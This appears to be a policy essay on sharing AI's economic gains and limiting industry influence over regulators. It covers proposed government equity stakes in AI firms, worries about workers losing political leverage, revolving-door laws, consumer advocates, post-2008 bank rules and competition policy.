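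A public wealth fund would give the public an income that rises with company profits. Norway's fund, which invests the country's oil revenue, holds more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 for each citizen (Zuckerman, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, 2026). An American fund as large per person would need more than $130 trillion, well above the combined value of all companies on the US stock market. Zuckerman notes that Norway had surplus money to invest, while the United States runs a deficit and would have to borrow to buy shares. That objection is much weaker if companies donate the shares.

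### The proposals for public stakes

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that AI companies pay a one-time 50 percent levy in shares. He reasoned that the public should own part of AI because developers had built their models on the work of writers and artists. On June 5, President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and said, "It would be a beautiful thing." *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces Trump's position partly to pressure from his supporters, including Steve Bannon, whose podcast had attacked AI companies for destroying jobs.

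OpenAI had raised the idea first. Its executives suggested giving the US government a 5 percent stake, according to the Financial Times, and Bloomberg reported that the company had approached the White House more than a year earlier. Deutscher (2026) summarizes both reports in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* and adds that the talks were at an early stage in July, that other developers might also give 5 percent, and that the plan might need an act of Congress.

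Anthropic showed more interest in taxes than in giving up shares. In October 2025 it published a list of possible responses to AI's economic effects, without endorsing them. The list included taxes on computing or AI use for a moderate disruption, and a national fund with stakes in AI companies for a faster one. But when Trump and OpenAI discussed actual stakes in June 2026, Anthropic was "sitting it out," according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026).

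The sums are large in total but modest when divided among 130 million households. The table uses the companies' mid-2026 valuations, about $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic.

| Public stake | Value | Per household, paid once |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of a company worth $1 trillion | $50 billion | $385 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $328 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $91 billion | $699 |
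| 50% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $909 billion | $6,988 |

To pay people every year, a fund would have to keep the shares and spend only the returns. Norway's government aims to spend about 3 percent of its fund a year. At that rate, the $50 billion stake would pay each household about $12 a year. By comparison, each percentage point of US income that shifts from workers to owners amounts to more than $300 billion a year, or over $2,300 per household. The company would have to be worth about $200 trillion for a 5 percent stake to offset a one-point shift.

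Supporters of public stakes can reply that the fund would grow when people needed it. If AI did replace most workers, AI companies might be worth many times what they are now, and a stake the government acquired in 2026 would have been cheap. But a fund that held shares only in AI developers would miss much of the gain. In the call center example, two-thirds of the savings went to the company that replaced its staff, which might be an airline or a bank. A corporate tax would collect part of that profit, as would a fund that owned a small share of every large company.

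### A fair share, a price or insurance

OpenAI's offer could be an attempt to share its success, a payment that officials extracted, or a way to buy protection.

The fairness argument is easiest to make for Sanders's plan, since people whose writing trained the models received little or nothing for it. But the argument does not justify any particular public share, whether 5 percent or 50 percent. A plan based on fairness would probably apply the same terms to every developer and leave safety and competition rules unchanged. OpenAI's proposal could still become such a plan, particularly if Congress wrote it into law.

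Fred McChesney's theory of rent extraction predicts that officials would first threaten the company and then leave it worse off. The administration did have ways to threaten companies. In the same week that the 5 percent figure became public, the Commerce Department lifted export controls it had imposed on an Anthropic model. Trump had also obtained a stake in Intel two weeks after demanding that its chief executive resign. But OpenAI itself reportedly approached the White House long before Trump publicly endorsed the idea, which makes extraction the least likely explanation for the original offer. Extraction may better explain what happens next if other developers feel they have to match OpenAI's offer.

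Zuckerman suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. The timing offers some support for this, since OpenAI was also asking the White House for relief from state AI laws in spring 2025. But giving away equity would be an expensive way to insure against regulation. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion faces a 40 percent chance of a strict law that would cut its value by a fifth, leaving shareholders with an expected $920 billion. If they gave away 5 percent of the company, they would come out ahead only if the gift reduced the chance of the law to below about 16 percent. By comparison, the super PAC Leading the Future started with $100 million, a five-hundredth of the gift's $50 billion cost.

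OpenAI gave up nothing by floating the idea of a donation, though, and may have gained goodwill from a president who likes owning shares. An actual donation would reduce the value of existing investors' holdings. If Anthropic made the same donation, Jane Street's $35 billion gain would shrink by at least $1.75 billion. Large investors would probably want something in return, so the other clauses of any bill would be the best evidence of its purpose. If a bill combined public shares with preemption of state laws or limits on liability, it would look like a way for investors to protect the rest of their holdings.

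### When the regulator owns shares

A government that collects 21 percent of corporate profits in tax already has a reason to regulate AI companies lightly, and owning shares in them would strengthen it. A 5 percent stake would raise the government's share of each dollar of profit from 21 cents to about 25 cents, and a 50 percent stake would raise it to about 60 cents.

The smaller stake could distort competition policy more than safety policy. Suppose the Federal Trade Commission could move $10 billion of yearly profit from OpenAI to a startup by blocking a merger. Tax revenue would stay the same, because the startup would owe what OpenAI no longer did. But the public fund would lose about $400 million a year, and the officials responsible for it would have reason to complain. Developers in which the government held no shares would be at a disadvantage.

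American regulators have faced a similar conflict with oil. The Minerals Management Service collected billions of dollars a year from offshore drilling and enforced the industry's safety rules. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, the Interior Department broke up the agency so that the officials who collected the money would no longer oversee safety. A national commission concluded that concern for revenue had weakened the agency's oversight. The oil company BP and its contractors made the decisions that led to the blowout, so the conflict of interest was at most one cause among several.

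A government can reduce the conflict by putting nonvoting shares in an independent fund and keeping the fund's managers away from regulators. Norway's oil fund avoids much of the problem by investing only abroad. An American AI fund could not do that, because the companies it was meant to own are American. Nonvoting shares would also keep a president from using the stake to choose executives or influence a model's answers to users, but they would give the public no say in how the company behaved.

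Dividends can also change what voters want. Alaska has paid residents a yearly share of its oil fund's earnings since 1982. In 1999, 83 percent of voters rejected a proposal to spend some of those earnings on public services. If Americans received AI dividends, more of them might oppose any rule that reduced the payments, though few would care if the payments were $12 a year.

### Whether workers would keep their leverage

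Taxes and funds can spread the gains from AI only if governments choose to use them. Some scholars fear that governments would have less reason to share those gains once companies and states no longer needed people to work.

In "Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?" (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explained why elites in the past gave up power. In their model, poor people can sometimes threaten a revolution, for instance during a depression. The elite could offer them money, but everyone knows it may stop paying once the danger has passed. Giving poor people the vote is a more credible concession, because they can keep taxing the rich in quieter years. Acemoglu and Robinson argued that this explains much of the expansion of voting in 19th-century Europe, including Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which followed riots in several cities.

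The elite's choice depends on what each option costs. If a revolution would cost it 60 percent of its wealth, repression 35 percent and higher taxes under democracy 20 percent, it extends the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson added in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) that repression is especially expensive for factory owners, because it disrupts production that depends on workers' cooperation. If AI ran the factories and the surveillance, repression might cost only 10 percent, and the elite would prefer it to democracy. The theory also gives reason to doubt one-time gifts of shares, because a government that can hand out AI dividends can also stop them. In 2016, Alaska's governor cut that year's payment to residents by about half.

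In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future with advanced AI to countries that live on oil revenue. A ruler funded by oil can neglect schools and roads because the treasury does not depend on productive citizens. Drago and Laine expect companies and governments that earn their income from AI to lose interest in people for the same reason. They think employers would first stop hiring junior staff and then replace more senior people, which is consistent with Barr's evidence about young workers. They want to spread control of AI widely and strengthen democratic institutions before this happens, so that people do not depend on payments from whoever owns the AI.

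*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues more broadly that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, the pressure to serve people weakens, even if no AI system rebels and nobody plans a coup. Losses in one area can speed up losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need many workers could use their profits to press for laws that suit them. In this account, even the owners of AI could eventually lose control, because any company that kept humans in charge would fall behind faster competitors. Amodei, one of those owners, has also warned that democracy may weaken if the economy no longer needs most people.

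The comparison with oil states rests on mixed evidence. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, Michael Ross found in "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001) that countries that exported more oil tended to be less democratic. But a country could be undemocratic for reasons unrelated to oil. In "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to 1800, and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they grew more dependent on oil and minerals.

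### Replies to the fear of lost leverage

Americans who don't work can still vote, and they can have a lot of political influence. Retired people, the clearest example, have almost no ability to strike, but few politicians dare to cut Social Security. In 2005, President George W. Bush proposed moving part of it into private accounts, and the plan never came to a vote although his party controlled both chambers of Congress. However, retirees have the support of workers who expect to draw the same pensions themselves, and permanently unemployed people might have fewer allies.

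Rich democracies have also been very durable. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. But every country they studied needed most of its adults to work, so their data cannot be used to separate the effect of wealth from that of workers' leverage.

Norway shows that a democracy can share wealth that takes little labor to produce. It was democratic long before it found oil in 1969, and it had strong unions and an honest civil service. Alaska was also a democracy before it began paying oil dividends. Both cases suggest that existing institutions matter more than the source of the income, which is encouraging for the United States if its institutions stay strong. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because Norwegians did not lose their jobs to the oil industry and the state has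 always relied on their taxes as well.

Automation may also be slow enough for people to protect themselves. Workers can gain leverage when machines do most of a job but not all. If AI handled nine-tenths of the work at a port, the people who did the rest could shut the port down by striking. In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers walked out for three days. They won a 62 percent raise over six years and later secured limits on automation.

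Few other workers can stop so much trade so quickly. A company can replace a striking customer service team with AI years before AI can do every job, so some workers would lose leverage early, and those who kept it might defend only themselves. The labor share has fallen about 11 points since 2000, which offers a partial test of whether workers lose political power as they lose income. In 2010, Congress still passed the largest expansion of public health coverage since the 1960s. The test is only partial because the companies that gained from the decline still needed well over 100 million people to come to work.

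## Rules meant to limit elite influence

Most rules against business influence mainly address one kind of influence. Wei and colleagues matched possible remedies to the channels of influence they had identified in AI policy, suggesting more transparency for lobbying and donations, stricter ethics reviews for people who move between industry and government, and independent funding for academics. They had no remedy for influence through friendship, status or shared identity, and called for more research.

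| Remedy | Influence it addresses | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Hidden lobbying and donations | Influence that everyone can already see |
| Waiting periods and forced sales of assets | Officials' job prospects and investments | Sincere beliefs and friendships |
| Public experts | Dependence on companies for facts | What officials do with the facts |
| Public advocates | The public's difficulty in organizing | Decisions made without a formal hearing |
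| Bank-style safety rules | Fear that a lender's failure will spread | Fear of losing growth and jobs |
| Competition policy | The profits and importance of dominant companies | Interests that rivals share, such as low taxes |

### Disclosure of lobbying and donations

US lobbyists must report on their lobbying every quarter and on political contributions twice a year. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), by Congress's audit office, GAO, examines whether they do. For the filing years 2016 to 2025, federal prosecutors in Washington received 12,391 referrals about lobbyists who had not filed. By December 2025, prosecutors had closed about 46 percent of these because the lobbyists had since filed. The audit measures compliance, and it is hard to find good evidence that disclosure changes what governments decide.

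American lobbying reports name the agencies and chambers of Congress that a lobbyist contacted, but not the individual officials. The European Commission publishes records of its senior members' meetings with lobbyists. Critics used those records to calculate industry's share of the meetings on AI, which they could not have done from the American reports.

Disclosure helps most when a rival is ready to use the information. Super PACs have to name their donors, so Alex Bores's opponents in New York could attack him over money linked to Anthropic. Disclosure would have revealed less about David Sacks, who explained his views on AI on a popular podcast.

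### Waiting periods and forced sales

Waiting periods bar former officials from lobbying their old colleagues, usually for a year or two. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments* explains that US law focuses on attempts to influence former colleagues. A Treasury official can therefore usually join a private credit firm immediately after leaving office, as long as someone else contacts the Treasury on the firm's behalf.

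Waiting periods keep some former politicians out of lobbying. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) compared US states that adopted them with states that did so later or never. The share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving office fell from 6.1 percent to about 2.2 percent. Some may have advised clients without registering, which the study would miss.

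But the laws also discouraged people from running for office. The average number of new candidates fell from 0.92 to 0.78, and incumbents' chance of facing no opponent rose from 28 percent to about 37 percent. Moderates and independents were the most likely to decide against running, probably because candidates with strong ideological motives cared less about a later lobbying career.

Regulators may respond in a similar way. *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that commissioners in states with revolving door laws had less expertise and served shorter terms. This could be a serious problem in AI, because few people understand the most advanced models and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can.

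Some officials also avoid the rules by keeping their pay low enough to be exempt. Senior federal employees face a one-year restriction only if their salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door Comes With Tradeoffs*, examined the records of 22 million federal employees and found 33 agencies where suspiciously many salaries were just below the threshold. They estimated that about half the staff in these agencies would give up an average of $6,400 a year to avoid the restriction. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, which was exempt until 2013, the pattern appeared only in 2014. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, found that congressional staff also kept their pay below the threshold for a similar rule.

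The SEC's change also provides some of the best evidence that job prospects affect enforcement. SEC attorneys above the threshold pursued more enforcement once the restriction applied. Results elsewhere are mixed. Brancaccio and Kang (2025), cited by Fisman and colleagues, studied state limits on the later jobs of officials who help issue municipal bonds. The bonds became less complex, which suggests that the banks selling them had less influence. But *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) found that such laws lowered industrial electricity prices only temporarily and otherwise had little effect on prices.

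Kalmenovitz and colleagues used a model to compare possible reforms. Extending the federal restriction to two years would reduce leniency by only 0.5 percent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 percent. Doubling the chance of catching and reprimanding lenient regulators would cut leniency by half, but also reduce the supply of recruits by 4.1 percent. These are simulations, but they suggest that supervising regulators more closely would reduce leniency more than extending limits on their next job.

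Waiting periods do little about investors who enter government, such as several members of President Trump's AI task force. The main remedy for them is selling assets. US tax law makes this easier by letting officials postpone capital gains tax if they reinvest in Treasury bonds or diversified funds.

A diversified fund may still leave an official heavily invested in AI. If AI companies made up 40 percent of a stock index, an official who exchanged $10 million of Nvidia shares for a fund tracking that index would still have $4 million in AI. Treasury bonds would avoid this problem. Stakes in venture funds and private startups can be hard to sell, which gives their owners a reason to seek waivers like the ones Sacks received. Little research has examined whether forced sales change officials' decisions.

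### Experts on the public payroll

An agency with its own engineers can check a developer's statements about a model without relying on industry, but only while politicians are willing to pay for those engineers. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it similar in-house advice on science and technology. The office produced about 750 reports before a new Republican majority stopped funding it in 1995. Its budget was only about $20 million a year, so its closure had more to do with politics than with cost.

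Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests advanced models, often before their release. It has relied on developers to give it access voluntarily, so a company unhappy with its findings could give it less. Its first chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor who had backed Anthropic. The government wanted someone who knew the industry well, and many such people had invested in it.

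Better information may not lead to different rules. Tran and colleagues cite a survey in which 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued public comments that contained data and technical recommendations. But they also cite Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no related change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often cite comments mainly to protect their rules in court. In-house experts might have more influence than outsiders, but neither source tested that.

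### A seat for the public

A stronger regulator can also be a more attractive target for capture. The federal agencies whose staff kept their salaries below the threshold tended to have more independent powers, such as the ability to file their own lawsuits. These agencies also attracted more lobbying from high-paying industries.

*Tripartism* (1991), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, argues that the conditions that help regulators and companies cooperate also encourage capture. If an inspector deals with the same company for years, each can punish the other later for cheating, so both have reason to cooperate and avoid expensive legal fights. But a long relationship also lets each learn whether the other would keep a corrupt bargain. Governments can make such bargains harder by rotating inspectors or limiting their discretion, but these rules also make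 honest cooperation harder.

Their solution was to add a third party. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, proposed giving a public interest group three rights:

- access to all the information the regulator has;
- a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate;
- the same power as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the law.

The group might be a union in a dispute over workplace safety, or flour millers in a dispute over the price of wheat. Companies could try to capture the group too, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place. They described their case as purely theoretical. A reply, *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, argued that they had not taken the many subtle forms of interest-group influence seriously enough.

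The best evidence comes from electricity regulation, which uses a milder version of the idea. Since the early 1970s, 33 US states have created public offices that represent consumers when commissions set electricity rates. These advocates can examine a utility's evidence, call their own witnesses and appeal to the courts. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) studied 1,349 rate reviews between 1980 and 2007. Commissions in states with advocates allowed utilities a return on shareholders' investment 0.45 percentage points lower than commissions in states without them. The overall average was 13.5 percent.

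That difference reduced the average utility's operating income by $7.9 million, or 3.7 percent. By comparison, a typical advocate's office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million in 2009. Households also paid less relative to businesses, so some of their savings may have come from other customers.

A case in Illinois shows how an advocate can change a decision. In 2006, the utility Commonwealth Edison asked for an 11 percent return. The Citizens Utility Board hired an expert who used a different method to argue for a much lower figure. The commission allowed 10.045 percent, less than its own staff had recommended.

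*Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Bergh, 2006) found that political conditions predicted the creation of state advocates better than economic conditions did. Fremeth and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between states, so their estimate depends heavily on the 16 states that created advocates after 1980. If those states became friendlier to consumers in other ways at the same time, the estimate may overstate the advocates' effect.

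By its own estimate, OPIC, a Texas agency that represents insurance customers, saved them over $13 million in fiscal year 2025, or more than $10 for each dollar it spent on work involving insurance rates and policy forms. The estimate counts savings from rate increases that were only postponed.

Utility advocates can already influence how much households pay for the power lines and power plants that serve data centers, which is an important AI issue. A utility commission must hold a hearing and justify its decision with evidence, or a court may overturn it. Advocates would be harder to use in AI safety because the White House Accord on AI provides no such hearing and no decision that an outside group could appeal.

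Insurance advocates could also question how much of policyholders' money insurers lend to data centers. But an advocate's office that judges its success by lower premiums might oppose safer investments or larger reserves, because customers would probably pay part of the cost.

### What governments did to banks after 2008

After 2008, governments tried to make banks safer and easier to close, so that officials would be less afraid to let a large lender fail. Ethics rules and advocates do not help with that fear.

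Capital requirements make banks fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first. A bank with $100 billion of loans and $4 billion of capital fails if it loses $5 billion, while one with $12 billion of capital would survive the same loss. In the decade after early 2009, the largest US banks more than doubled their capital relative to the riskiness of their assets.

Stress tests estimate whether a bank's capital would last through a severe recession. The first major US test, in 2009, found that 10 of 19 banks needed a combined $75 billion more capital. Large banks must also write "living wills," which explain how they could fail without a public rescue. In 2016, regulators found that the plans of five of the eight largest US banks were not credible and told the banks to fix them.

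These reforms seem to have made investors less confident that the government would rescue a failing bank. In "The Decline of Too Big to Fail" (2019), Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu compared large banks' borrowing costs with their risk of failure. After Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, investors thought a government rescue was much less likely, and large banks paid more to borrow at a given level of risk. Lehman's failure, rather than the reforms, may explain part of the change.

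Officials may still avoid using the plans in a crisis. Swiss authorities had prepared a plan for Credit Suisse, but in March 2023 they arranged its sale to UBS instead and promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses. Lawmakers can also weaken reforms over time. Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive had urged Congress in 2015 to exempt banks of its size from the strictest rules. Congress loosened them in 2018, and the bank failed in 2023.

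Tighter bank rules also moved some lending outside the banking system. In "The Rise of Shadow Banking" (2021), Rustom Irani and colleagues found that US banks with less capital kept fewer of their corporate loans, and that nonbank lenders took their place. Higher requirements for banks alone could therefore push more data center debt into private credit funds, which regulators know less about.

| Reform | Lenders to AI companies | AI companies |
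|---|---|---|
| Capital requirements | Banks and insurers already have them, and regulators could raise them for data center loans | A poor fit, except for companies that issue large guarantees |
| Stress tests | Could include a crash in which tenants stop paying and used chips become almost worthless | Could cover guarantees and long leases |
| Plans for orderly failure | Useful for large insurers and lenders whose failure could spread | Could explain who would keep a failed developer's models running and secure |

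A capital rule could leave the life insurer described earlier with a larger cushion against losses. In the worse case, losses on its $2.16 billion of data center loans left it with a cushion of only $80 million. If regulators had required extra capital equal to 10 percent of the loans, the cushion would have been $216 million larger, or $296 million.

A similar rule for Nvidia's guarantees would require new authority. US regulators can place some large nonbank financial firms under Federal Reserve supervision, but a company that earns most of its revenue from chips would not qualify. If Nvidia had to keep cash equal to 10 percent of its maximum exposure of $118 billion, it would set aside $11.8 billion.

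None of these reforms would make the economy less dependent on AI construction. A government could be confident that every bank would survive a crash and still decide against a tax because it feared investment would fall.

### Competition policy when rivals own shares in each other

Besides lowering prices, competition policy can make it harder for an industry to organize. In the earlier lobbying example, any one of the five companies would pay for the $20 million campaign alone. If 50 companies shared the same gain, each would get only $10 million, so none would pay for it alone. They could still share the cost through a trade association, but some would be tempted to let the others pay.

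Investments between rivals complicate this remedy. Court filings showed in early 2025 that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic. Suppose Google wins a customer who would have brought Anthropic $100 million of profit and brings Google the same. Google's stake means it bears $14 million of Anthropic's loss, so it gains only $86 million. It may also lose revenue from the computing it sells to Anthropic. Google still has good reason to compete, but less than it would without the stake.

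Economists disagree about how much shared ownership affects competition. In "Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that US airfares were 3 to 7 percent higher because the same large investors owned shares in competing airlines. In 2022, Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reexamined the evidence and found no such effect. Both studies examined investors who owned shares in several airlines, so they are only indirect evidence about an AI company that owns shares in its rival.

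Merger law often does not apply to smaller stakes. Britain's competition authority reviewed Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, and decided in 2024 and 2025 that none qualified for a full merger investigation. US law generally bars people from serving as directors of two competing companies, but that rule does not stop one company from owning part of another.

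Forcing a company to sell its stake in a smaller rival can hurt that rival. After a court ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search, the US Justice Department proposed making it sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would reduce its value and its ability to raise money. In March 2025, the department dropped the proposal and asked instead for advance notice of future AI investments. Anthropic had an interest in the result, but it was also one of the competitors that the case was supposed to help.

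Some rules can make a market more concentrated, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and compliance staff over more sales. In "Privacy and Market Concentration" (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied websites' use of outside technology suppliers after Europe's main privacy law took effect in 2018. Within a week, websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers, and the market had become 17 percent more concentrated because smaller suppliers lost more business than Google did.

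Lawmakers can exempt small companies by setting a revenue limit, as New York did in its AI law. Exemptions protect new competitors, but they can also encourage companies to keep their revenue just below the limit, as federal employees did with their salaries.
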